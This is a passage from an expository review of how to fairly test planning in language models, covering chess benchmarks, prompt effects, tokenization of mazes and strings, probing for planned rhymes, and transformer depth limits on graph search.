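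Carlini then used software to construct a different sequence of moves leading to each position in a set of chess puzzles. The moves were legal but absurd. The model solved only half as many puzzles when it received the absurd history, although the board was the same. The history may have led it to imitate weak players, which would be a misreading of the task rather than a lack of skill. Or it may have made the model lose track of the pieces, which would be a failure at chess itself. Carlini could not tell from the scores which explanation was right.

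### When a good answer counts as an illegal move

Much of the completion model's apparent trouble with the rules of chess came from the last step, writing down the answer. In Acher's 439 games between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Stockfish, 70 (16%) ended because the model gave something other than a legal move.

Acher listed the 70 outputs, and 53 were "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the beginning of it. All but one of the full "1-0" outputs came when the model was playing Black, so they amounted to resignations. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced checkmate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, while four were unclear. In another six games, the model was promoting a pawn and its output stopped before the letter for the new piece, at least partly because Acher had capped answers at five or six tokens. Five more outputs were the start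 of a written comment. The remaining six, or 1.4% of the games, looked like ordinary moves but broke the rules.

An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games (99%). Its moves were in the correct format, but the pieces could not make them. The other model's rate was 16%, and most of that came from answers that had little to do with how pieces move. A table of illegal-move rates would hide this difference in the kind of error.

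Acher considered asking for another move whenever the model wrote "1-0" but decided against it because this might test a corrected GPT rather than GPT. Dynomight was more lenient. According to the procedure quoted in a comment under Hackaday's report, software restricted the open models to legal moves, while OpenAI's models had up to ten tries and the program played a random legal move for them if all ten failed. Such rules stop a formatting slip from ending the game, but they also hide cases where a model has lost track of the board.

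(A stray space at the end of a chess prompt can also spoil the answer, because of the way models divide text into tokens.)

### LLM CHESS

The *LLM CHESS* benchmark (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these failures. On each turn the model can ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It writes moves in UCI, a notation for chess software that gives only the starting and finishing squares, as in "e2e4". It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action or uses up ten exchanges without moving. The first opponent picks legal moves at random. A win counts as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 0, so a model that followed the procedure and also moved at random would average about 50.

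The 29 models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through what Kolasani and colleagues call instruction-following errors. Their games averaged about 37 turns for each side, so the models made one of these errors roughly once every 50 turns. The 15 reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games to such errors and none by checkmate. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, failed to complete 60% of its games but won more than half of the rest.

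The procedure does not explain every model's poor results. GPT-4o lost no games to instruction-following errors, but it still won only 3.3% of its games, lost 6.7% and drew the rest. Its score of about 48 is what random moves should earn, so it showed little sign of planning under that prompt. Instruction-following errors are also not purely about format, because they include repeated illegal moves, which a model may make because it does not track the pieces correctly.

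Kolasani and colleagues then varied the conditions for two reasoning models on their low-effort settings.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt; the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn in plain characters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
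| Board in FEN, a compact one-line code | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No access to legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0 | 76.7 |

At the same effort, o4-mini's score rose from 73 to 97 when it no longer had to request information, and to 95 when only the board notation changed. Board notation made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini's score. Removing access to legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 25 points but raised o4-mini's by 13. Dynomight had also found that models played worse when the legal moves were listed.

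Each score comes from only 30 games, so its standard error could be as high as 9 points. The largest gains for o4-mini are too big to put down to luck, but its rise without legal moves and most of the differences for Grok 3 Mini could be due to chance. The opponent was also so weak that a score near 100 is little evidence of deep planning. Against a real chess program, the best model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, o3 on low effort, reached an Elo of only about 758.

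### An automatic search for better prompts

Researchers who vary a prompt by hand may miss a wording that would have worked better. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used six prompt-optimization programs to search for better prompts for eight models. They developed the prompts on 559 chess puzzles and tested them on another 559. Some of the programs rewrite the instructions, some add solved examples, and some do both. Every search began with the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", the position in FEN and a list of legal moves.

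Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.57 percentage points from 26.30% of puzzles solved to 33.87%. It passed GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, which had both started ahead of it. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one program. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but 14 of 43 were positive, and chance alone would produce about two. However, the examples that one program added lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.72% to 23.20%.

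These effects are much smaller than those seen in 2023 and 2024, when a change of prompt could turn near-useless play into competent play. This is partly because the starting prompt already gave the position and the legal moves. The length of the answers may also matter. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark averaged more than 1,500 and 8,000 tokens per answer, respectively, and neither improved significantly. A model that can reason about the task in writing may depend less on how well the prompt presents it. But this is only a guess, because two other models that answered in about a dozen tokens did not improve either.

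Prompts that suited one model often failed to suit another. Lesort and colleagues tried each of seven of the best prompts on seven models other than the one the software had developed it for. The average score rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that had raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score so much lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, while the prompt developed for a much weaker model, Jev 1.13, raised the scores of all seven at least slightly.

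### Unequal instructions for people and machines

Comparisons between people and machines are also difficult because people usually receive help that is not apparent from the published score. Before an experiment, someone explains the task to them, lets them practise and often corrects their mistakes. When Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on nested sentences, as described in the previous section, only the people had this help. A typical nested sentence is "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between.

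The human advantage disappeared once Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models performed just as well on sentences nested more deeply than any tested in people. Lampinen also went back to the human data and found signs that people may have been no better than chance on the difficult structures at first. The original comparison therefore gave people practice that the models didn't get.

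Instructions can also change whether people look like planners. Psychologists often study this with the two-stage task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A player first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage about 70% of the time, and to the other option's second stage the rest of the time. There the player makes another choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of a reward drift slowly over the session.

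Someone who plans uses these probabilities. Suppose the best choice at one second stage is rewarded 60% of the time and the best choice at the other is rewarded 20% of the time. The first choice that usually leads to the better stage then has a 48% chance of a reward (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2), against 32% for the alternative. Someone who doesn't plan can repeat whatever first choice came before a reward. The two strategies differ after a rare transition.

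| Previous round | Repeating what paid | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Same first choice | Same first choice |
| Rare transition, reward | Same first choice | Switch |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Same first choice |

If a rare transition led to a reward, a planner should switch to the other option, because that option usually leads to the place where the reward was.

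People in these experiments typically behaved like a mixture of the two columns, and many psychologists concluded that a planning system and a simpler reward-driven system were both at work. In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants more detailed instructions, with a story that explained why each event in the task happened. These participants made mostly planned choices, with little if any sign of the simpler strategy. The researchers also simulated players who always planned but had a mistaken idea of how the task worked, and the standard analysis could make these players look like a mixture too. (Some habits can also imitate planning in this task, which is the opposite problem.)

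The usual instructions had probably made some people who were planning look as if they were only partly planning, because those people had misunderstood the task. If psychologists had compared them with a program that had the exact transition probabilities built in, the program might have seemed the better planner simply because it had the correct rules.

Task demands can also distort comparisons between models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability, using tasks that included analogies, word prediction and grammar. The grammar test, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, used the same two methods as Hu and Levy's experiments, asking the model a question and comparing probabilities directly. The more demanding versions produced lower scores, and the drop was largest for models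 with fewer parameters and less training data.

A question format that is harder for small models can exaggerate the benefit of making a model bigger. Suppose a small model would score 70% on an undemanding test and a large one 80%, but the question format lowers the small model's score by 18 points and the large one's by only 2. A researcher who used only that format would report scores of 52% and 78%, a gain of 26 points, when the models differed by only 10 points in the ability being tested. A planning ability that seems to appear suddenly in larger models may therefore already have been present in smaller models that failed the test because of its format.

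### Removing an obstacle or supplying part of the answer

A more helpful prompt can also cause the opposite error by supplying some of the planning. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning*, trained small language models on chess puzzles by rewarding good moves. Their prompt gave the position, explained how the pieces move, listed the legal moves, and told the model to compare candidate moves and consider the opponent's likely reply to each. When the researchers left out the legal moves, the models learned nothing meaningful.

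The list of possible moves made up for a deficiency in the models. Hwang and colleagues gave six versions that had not yet had the chess training a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0%. A system that cannot work out the effect of a move cannot search ahead reliably, and the list removed the need for a related task, working out which moves were possible. In Blocksworld, a list of available actions would likewise replace much of what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, one of the two planning abilities they separated.

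This list may also have given away some answers, because Hwang and colleagues wrote the moves in standard chess notation, which marks a check with "+" and a checkmate with "#". In one of their printed examples, the list includes "Qg7#", and the trained model chose that move after reasoning that placed the black king in the center of the board, although it was in the corner. One example does not prove that the model was following the mark, but a program with no knowledge of chess could solve every mate-in-one puzzle by choosing a move that ends in "#".

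The models learned much less with UCI notation, which has no such marks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because UCI is rarer in language models' training text. The missing marks could also be a reason, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

One way to judge an addition to a prompt is to ask what the tester had to work out to write it. The instruction "Write one move per line" is the same for every problem and contains no information about any solution. A list of legal moves is different for each position, and a program had to apply the rules of chess to produce it.

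Fixed wording can still supply a method. An instruction to consider the opponent's reply to each candidate move tells the model how to look ahead. The model must still do the calculations, so a success would be evidence that it can carry out the procedure, but not that it would have done so without the instruction. Researchers who want to know whether a model plans without prompting should leave such instructions out.

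Solved examples are the hardest additions to classify. If the prompt for the tower problem includes a complete plan for the same arrangement of blocks in different colors, a model could produce the right six moves by changing the color names. The tester can check for this by replacing the example with one that has the same format but needs a different sequence of moves. If the model still succeeds, the original example was probably showing it how to answer, but if it fails, it may have been copying the plan.

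The earlier check, giving the same help to a system that cannot plan, does not need a second language model. A program that picks at random from 25 legal moves will solve 4% of puzzles that need a single move, so a model given the same list has to beat 4% before its score is evidence of more than random choice. The random opponent in *LLM CHESS* provides this kind of baseline, which is why GPT-4o's score of 48 gives so little information about any chess ability it might have.

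Fixing the answer format can lower the estimate of a model's ability as well as raise it. Hwang and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two chess moves. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in a usable form. The version with additional training to follow instructions scored 52.4%. The difference of almost 40 points came from something other than chess ability, and the higher score was still barely better than guessing.

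A prompt that contained part of the answer should help almost any model that can read it, but the best prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite hurt most other models. Its three or so solved examples therefore probably suited that model's peculiarities rather than giving away solutions. Lesort and colleagues also tested whether prompts developed on puzzles improved play in short games against Stockfish, and found no significant reduction in the average severity of the models' errors. Some improvement would be likely if the prompts had brought out a general chess ability, though the results varied too much between runs to rule out a small improvement.

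Which score is relevant sometimes depends on the ability being tested. Grok 3 Mini's score of 61.7 with a list of legal moves is the relevant one for whether it can choose well among possible moves, because the list removes an obstacle to doing so. But the list also supplies part of what a model must work out when it plans from the rules of chess and a picture of the board, so the relevant score for that ability is the 36.7 it got without the list.

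## How tokenization changes what a planning test measures

A person looking at a maze drawn in text characters can see which gaps line up vertically. A language model receives the drawing as a sequence of tokens, whose boundaries often don't match the cells of the maze. The model can therefore misread a maze it could otherwise have solved, and its low score will look like a failure of planning.

Most language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding or a similar method. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes and counts which two neighboring symbols occur together most often in a large body of text. It adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3). A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The model receives only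 an ID number for each token, which doesn't show the characters in it, so the model has to learn them from its training text.

### A maze in tokens

Suppose a tokenizer has learned four merges for the wall symbol, in this order: `#` and `#` make `##`, `##` and `##` make `####`, `####` and `##` make `######`, and `##` and `#` make `###`. It also joins up to three dots, which mark open floor. Three rows of a maze then become these tokens:

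| Row | Tokens | Cells in each token |
|---|---|---|
| `######.###` | `######` `.` `###` | 6, 1, 3 |
| `####...###` | `####` `...` `###` | 4, 3, 3 |
| `####.#####` | `####` `.` `####` `#` | 4, 1, 4, 1 |

The way from the top gap to the bottom one is down, left, left, down. To find it, a model has to work out which column each gap is in, and the first column of a token depends on the lengths of all the tokens before it in the row:

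column(*k*) = 1 + length(1) + … + length(*k* − 1).

The top and bottom gaps are each the second token in their row. The top gap is in column 7 because the token before it covers six cells, and the bottom gap is in column 5 because the token before it covers four. The merges are also irregular, since six walls make one token but five make two.

If the model treats the first token as five walls, it will place the top gap in column 6 and answer "down, left, down". That plan is correct for the misread map, but on the real map the last move runs into a wall, so the scoring program marks the plan as illegal.

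Writing the top row as `# # # # # # . # # #` gives each cell its own token, usually joined to a neighboring space. The gap is then the seventh token, so the model can locate it by counting tokens, regardless of how many characters each one contains. A list of connected cells, such as "row 1, column 7 joins row 2, column 7", removes the need to count as well.

Some researchers avoid the problem when they train models on mazes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one token per cell, which marks the cell as a wall, a path, the start or the goal. *AlphaMaze* (2025) gives each cell one token for its coordinates and another for its walls.

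### Separating the symbols

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, measured how much separation helps on tasks simpler than planning. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini counted the a's in random strings of a's and b's, with 1,000 strings per length range. The researchers wrote the strings in four formats, but only the last, which used extra separators, reliably made every letter its own token, because spaces and commas tend to merge with the letters next to them. The table gives the percentage of correct counts when the model answered immediately and when it reasoned in writing first.

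| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, written | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, neither change helped much alone. Separating the letters raised the score from 6.4% to only 7.9% when the model had to answer immediately, and written reasoning about an unbroken string lowered it to 2.0%. Together, the two changes raised it to 56.1%. Testing an excuse by removing one obstacle at a time can therefore mislead, because a tester who had only separated the letters would have concluded that tokenization hardly mattered.

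Tokenization doesn't account for all the errors, though. Even with one token per letter, the model counted b's correctly in 70.8% of the longer strings, but a's in only 56.1%. Separating the letters also helped less on tasks that require an ordered answer, as planning does. When the model reversed random strings, separating the letters raised accuracy from 8.6% to 38.1% for strings of 10 to 15 letters, but only from 0.4% to 4.7% for strings of 25 to 30.

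Merged tokens can also help a model. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, asked two GPT models and two settings of Claude 3.7 which quarter of a grid contained an X. The grids had up to 300 cells on a side, and the other cells held dots separated by spaces. Accuracy improved when the researchers removed the spaces, which let GPT-4o's tokenizer merge as many as 32 dots into one token. But removing the spaces made the models worse at finding a hidden word in a grid of letters, because the tokenizer grouped the letters into arbitrary chunks. The first task needs only a rough location, and long runs of dots make the X stand out, while the second requires every letter. A tester therefore can't assume that separating every symbol gives the fairest test, because the best format depends on the task.

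The best evidence that some models have a deeper problem with maps comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*. They gave four models 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, either as a list of connected cells or as a drawing made of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the smallest mazes from the list but only 34% from the drawing. The drawing put each cell in quotation marks and separated the cells with commas, so cells merged by the tokenizer cannot explain the gap.

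However, the task differed between the two formats. The list specifies which neighboring cells connect. To get that from a drawing, a model has to match each cell with the one below it, which comes a whole row of tokens later. A model given the list therefore has less to work out about the map, much as a chess player given a list of legal moves has less to work out about the position.

### Counting cells in SokoBench

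Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The solution is to repeat the same move, so a model has no alternatives to compare and only has to get the number of moves right.

Monti and colleagues tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, on corridors of 5 to 100 cells in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. They present this as a possible limit on forward planning, but they attribute it to the models miscounting the map. If a model has a probability *p* of losing count at each cell, its probability of getting a corridor of length *L* right is about (1 − *p*)^*L*.

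That formula fits the general decline, but not the plateau on short corridors and the rapid fall after it that the researchers describe. If a constant error rate per cell produced 50% accuracy at 25 cells, accuracy would already be down to 76% at 10 cells. The error rate per cell probably rises with corridor length, as it would if the models could tell 5 cells from 6 but not 45 from 46. GPT-5-mini also did unexpectedly well at a length of about 50, and the researchers suspect memorization.

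A second experiment separates counting from planning more convincingly. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. Syntax errors occurred seven times in 320 attempts, so most failures came from valid PDDL that described the map incorrectly. In many of them, the player moved in the right direction but stopped short. Since the planning program does not make planning mistakes, these failures must have come from reading the map.

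Some answers in the first experiment left the player on the goal, where the box should have been. Monti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models ignored the rules. But a model that counted one cell too many would give the same answer, so these cases may be counting errors too.

SokoBench is good evidence that a failed planning test can reflect bad counting, but weak evidence that tokenization caused the miscounting, because the researchers did not vary tokenization. Tokenizers do merge text like runs of walls and empty spaces, but a vertical corridor puts each cell on its own line, which should prevent most merging between cells. GPT-5-mini still did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, even with the planning program. Monti and colleagues suspect that the many line breaks caused the difference. They also cite CharBench, a set of character-counting tests in which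 word length and the true count affected accuracy more than tokenization did.

### Two tokens for one word

The same text can be written as more than one sequence of tokens. Many tokenizers have one token for "February" and another for "February" with a space in front, and they could also build the word from smaller tokens.

A single space at the end of a chess prompt ruined the play of some open models. In the game record "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", a tokenizer normally attaches the space after "2." to the beginning of the next move, so a model learns to predict a token that starts with a space. If the prompt already ends with a space, the model has to predict a token without one, and that sequence is rare in its training data. Deleting the space adds no information about chess, so any improvement in play must come from skill the model already had.

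Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, studied how these duplicates affect a simple editing task. They put brackets around 5% of the significant words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In over 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the original word. The researchers call these "phantom edits" because the tokens changed but a reader would see no difference. For one Gemma model, 72% of phantom edits swapped one whole-word token for another, typically the versions with and without a space.

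When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, these edits fell to 0–5% of trials. Most models also left fewer words unchanged and made more real replacements. The researchers conclude that the models could already do the task and that the duplicate tokens had hidden this ability.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Blocking a spelling of the old word pushes a model toward a different word even if it wasn't already searching for one. Some phantom edits may also have been ordinary copying. A word right after an opening bracket has no space before it, so a model that dropped the bracket while copying would produce a different token for the same word. A better test would block the duplicate spellings from the start and check whether the new words fit the sentence.

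### Spelling that looks like lookahead

Tokenization can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a later token from the model's current activations and takes success as a sign of lookahead. The Gemma 2 tokenizer splits "despair" into "des" and "pair". If the probe predicts "pair" while the model is processing "des", it may have detected only the spelling of a word the model has already selected.

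Planning problems with invented names make this error easy to make. If every block has a random name that takes three tokens, and no two names begin with the same token, the first token determines the other two. A probe that used only the spelling of the names could correctly predict two-thirds of the tokens in names from one token earlier, and one-third from two tokens earlier, even if the model had no information about which block it would move next. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the first token of each name, predicted from a point before the name begins. The choice between "a" and "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment avoids the problem because the model makes it before writing any part of "accountant".

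*Where's the Plan?* uses probes to look for planned rhymes in the activations of language models, with ordinary text as a comparison. On ordinary text, the probes predicted tokens one or a few places ahead fairly well, but at eight places they did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. In the rhyming couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted ordinary text at that distance. Completing a half-written word could not explain predicting the rhyme so far ahead.

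Researchers studying rhyme also have to find the right token to examine. If the first line ends with "fright" and a comma, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them as separate tokens.

| Model family | Two tokens before the line break | One token before | Line-break token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 and Llama 3 | of | fright | comma and line break |
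| Gemma 3 | fright | comma | line break |

If an experimenter tested the token just before the line break in every model, they would be testing the rhyming word in two families and a comma in the third, Gemma. In the largest Gemma 3 model, replacing the activations at the comma had almost no effect on the rhyme, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the information. *Where's the Plan?* accounts for this by testing Gemma one token earlier.

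The same difference does not explain why only the largest Gemma 3 model in that study relied on the line break to carry the rhyme, because smaller Gemma 3 models use the same tokenizer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, also found a strong effect at the line break in only two sizes of Gemma model, and the first lines they print end without a comma, so there was no comma to merge.

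Maar and colleagues steered models from one rhyme to another and checked whether spelling could explain their results. If every word that rhymed with "night" ended in the same token, steering might have inserted that token without involving rhyme. But 67% to 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens in the Gemma models, and 51% were in Llama and Qwen. The words that the tokenizers split often had different last tokens. Among the rhymes for "rare", for instance, Gemma 2 splits "flair", "glare" and "despair", and only "despair" ends in a token that is also another word in the group.

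They then repeated the analysis using only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, and the results hardly changed. This check covers the word that sets the rhyme but not the word the model writes in reply, which could still span several tokens. When a Gemma model rhymes better than a Llama model, its larger vocabulary may therefore be part of the reason. Comparisons between model sizes within a family are safer because all sizes share a tokenizer.

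### Bad reading or bad planning

Whether a tokenization failure should count against a model depends on whether reading the problem is separate from planning. The case for excusing the failure is that the same network can do much better when only the spacing changes, which leaves the information in the problem the same and supplies no part of the answer. A chess player who loses because the board is badly lit hasn't shown a lack of skill at chess, and under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, difficulty with token boundaries is likewise independent of planning.

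On the other hand, the tokenizer is a permanent part of the system, and people will give the model maps and tables as they find them. A model that can solve a maze only after someone converts it to a list of connections can't plan from a drawing. A reasoning model can also try to work around the tokenizer by copying out the map one cell at a time before it plans. The models in SokoBench wrote long stretches of reasoning and still got the length wrong, which is harder to excuse than a mistake in an immediate answer.

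Testers can often tell whether a particular failure came from misreading the input or from faulty reasoning by scoring the two steps separately. Bai and colleagues did this in a task where models had to reflect an X across the center line of a grid. On the largest grids, every model scored 0%. But Claude 3.7's reflections were always correct for the position where it had read the X, so its errors came from misreading the grid. The GPT models also made mistakes in the reflection itself, and on some grids as few as 20% of their answers were consistent with the position they had read.

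A tester could do the same with Sokoban by asking the model for the positions of the player, box, goal and walls before asking for the plan. If the plan works on the model's version of the map but fails on the real one, that points to a reading error. If it fails on both, the model went wrong even with the map it described. The method assumes that the model plans from the map it wrote down.

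## How much computation the model may use before it answers

A model that has read a maze correctly still has to find a route, and it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces a token. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's activations take in information from other tokens, and the network then updates them. If *X*ₗ stands for all the activations that enter layer *l*, then

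*X*ₗ₊₁ = *X*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*X*ₗ),

where *F*ₗ is whatever layer *l* has learned to compute. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the network. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process, but it processes them in parallel, so the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same.

Reasoning tokens let a model compute in more sequential steps. Within a pass, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed. When the model writes a token, a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore run a calculation through as many as 4,000 layers in sequence, although anything that returns to the bottom has to fit into the written tokens.

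Some experimental models have no fixed depth. Millière and Rathkopf describe one by Geiping and colleagues that can run the same block of layers many times before it writes anything. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Only the amount of computation had changed, so the early mistake did not show that the model could not understand the sentence.

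### The constant-time argument

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues from this limit that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Its example is deciding whether a statement follows from a set of others in first-order logic. A program can eventually confirm any statement that follows, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. A language model takes the same time to say yes or no in either case, so it can't be working out the answer in general.

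(Strictly speaking, each token takes longer as the text grows, because there are more earlier tokens to consult. The number of sequential steps is what stays constant.)

The argument does show that a single pass is limited on problems of growing size, which agrees with the theoretical results that Millière and Rathkopf cite. But the problems in a planning test have a limited size, and the argument does not show which of them are too big for a single pass. A pocket calculator can add, even though it works in a fixed time and only on numbers of up to eight digits. In the same way, a network that looks three moves ahead in every position is using lookahead, even if it could never look thirty moves ahead. Maar and colleagues make a similar point about rhyme when they say that people are limited planners in general but still plan ahead when they speak.

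The argument also assumes that the model answers immediately. If it writes more for a harder problem, its total computation is no longer constant. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that step-by-step prompts, or training on step-by-step data, change the original prompt or training. They also reported that such prompts barely improved the planning scores of the models they tested. Their objection is fair when the prompt supplies the method, but it is weaker against reasoning models, which write at length without being told what method to use.

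Even without writing anything before its answer, a network can look further ahead than one step per layer. Researchers usually study this with graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by connections. A planning problem can be represented as a graph in which each state is a node and each action is a connection. Suppose one layer records, for every node, which nodes are one step away. The next layer can combine the records of neighboring nodes to cover two steps, and the layers after that can cover four and then eight.

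Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps ahead before each move. That is 5 steps with 5 layers, 33 with 8 and 129 with 10. They also proved that two layers are enough to search an entire graph if the model writes down every node it visits and turns back at dead ends. A model can therefore do the same search by using more layers per move or by writing out more moves.

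These proofs show that suitable settings of the network's parameters exist, but ordinary training may not find them.

### Choosing between identical branches

Researchers test whether it does with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave one central node. In this one, node 7 is at the center:

- 7 – 2 – 9 – 4
- 7 – 5 – 1 – 8
- 7 – 3 – 6 – 0

The model receives the connections as a shuffled list of pairs ("9 4, 7 5, 6 0, 7 2, 1 8, 3 6, 2 9, 7 3, 5 1"), along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8. It has to name the first node on the path between them, which is 5. The connections near the start don't show which node is correct, because 2, 5 and 3 each connect to 7 and to one other node. A model that picks one of the three at random will be right a third of the time. The easiest reliable method is to work backward from 8 to 1, from 1 to 5, and from 5 to 7. The numbers are different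 in every graph, so memorizing answers doesn't help.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained two transformers and one non-transformer network, Mamba, to write out the whole path. Each network trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape and learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, each found the right path about as often as it would have by picking a branch at random.

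Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the failure to how language models are trained. The model learns to predict each token of the correct answer while it can see all the earlier ones. Once it has seen "7 5", it can find the next node by looking for the other pair that contains 5. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

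The shortcut works for every node except the first. To predict the first node, the model has to perform every backward step correctly, and a partly correct method does no better than guessing. If training had to pick the operation for each step from ten candidates, there would be 1,000 combinations for a three-step path and 10 million for a seven-step path, and nothing would indicate when a combination was nearly right.

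Several experiments support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Networks trained on the path in reverse learned the task, because each step back from the goal has only one possible continuation. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks then failed to learn even the training examples.

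Models also have trouble joining routes that they saw separately in training. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, cite an earlier finding that accuracy drops from over 90% on more familiar routes to about 60% on routes that need more joining. They improved such results by training models to predict several tokens ahead, which again suggests that the training method was part of the problem.

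### Learning from easy and hard problems together

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had much more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, despite the title. They trained six-layer transformers to find the next node on a path through more varied graphs. When they generated the graphs at random, most needed only one or two steps of lookahead, and the resulting model did badly on graphs that needed five. When they made every lookahead depth from 1 to 20 equally common in the training data, the model became nearly perfect at all of them. Another model, trained on depths up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

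The mixture probably helps because a network can learn the shallow problems first and then extend the same method. Saparov and colleagues found evidence of the doubling method inside the trained networks, which stored a set of reachable nodes for each node and merged it with the sets of other nodes. The formula from Ma and Sojoudi gives only 9 steps for six layers, so it is a guaranteed minimum for what a transformer can do, not an upper limit.

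The success did not extend to large graphs. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and neither using larger networks nor having them write out their search steps solved the problem. Most of these networks could use later tokens as well as earlier ones, which the models behind chatbots cannot do, but a more standard design had the same trouble with larger graphs.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

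Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tried to explain why one group had reported failure and the other success. They returned to star graphs and trained each model on paths of a single length, with only the first node as the answer. Models could not use the Clever Hans cheat because there were no later tokens to copy. Training on a single length also removed the easier problems from which a model could have built up a strategy. The table shows the longest path on which each model did significantly better than guessing when it had to answer without reasoning tokens.

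| Model | Preparation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 layers still failed at four steps. This is consistent with the earlier failure of Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, which occurred on graphs as small as two branches of length five, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024). That length included the start, so the path had four steps by Xu and colleagues' count.

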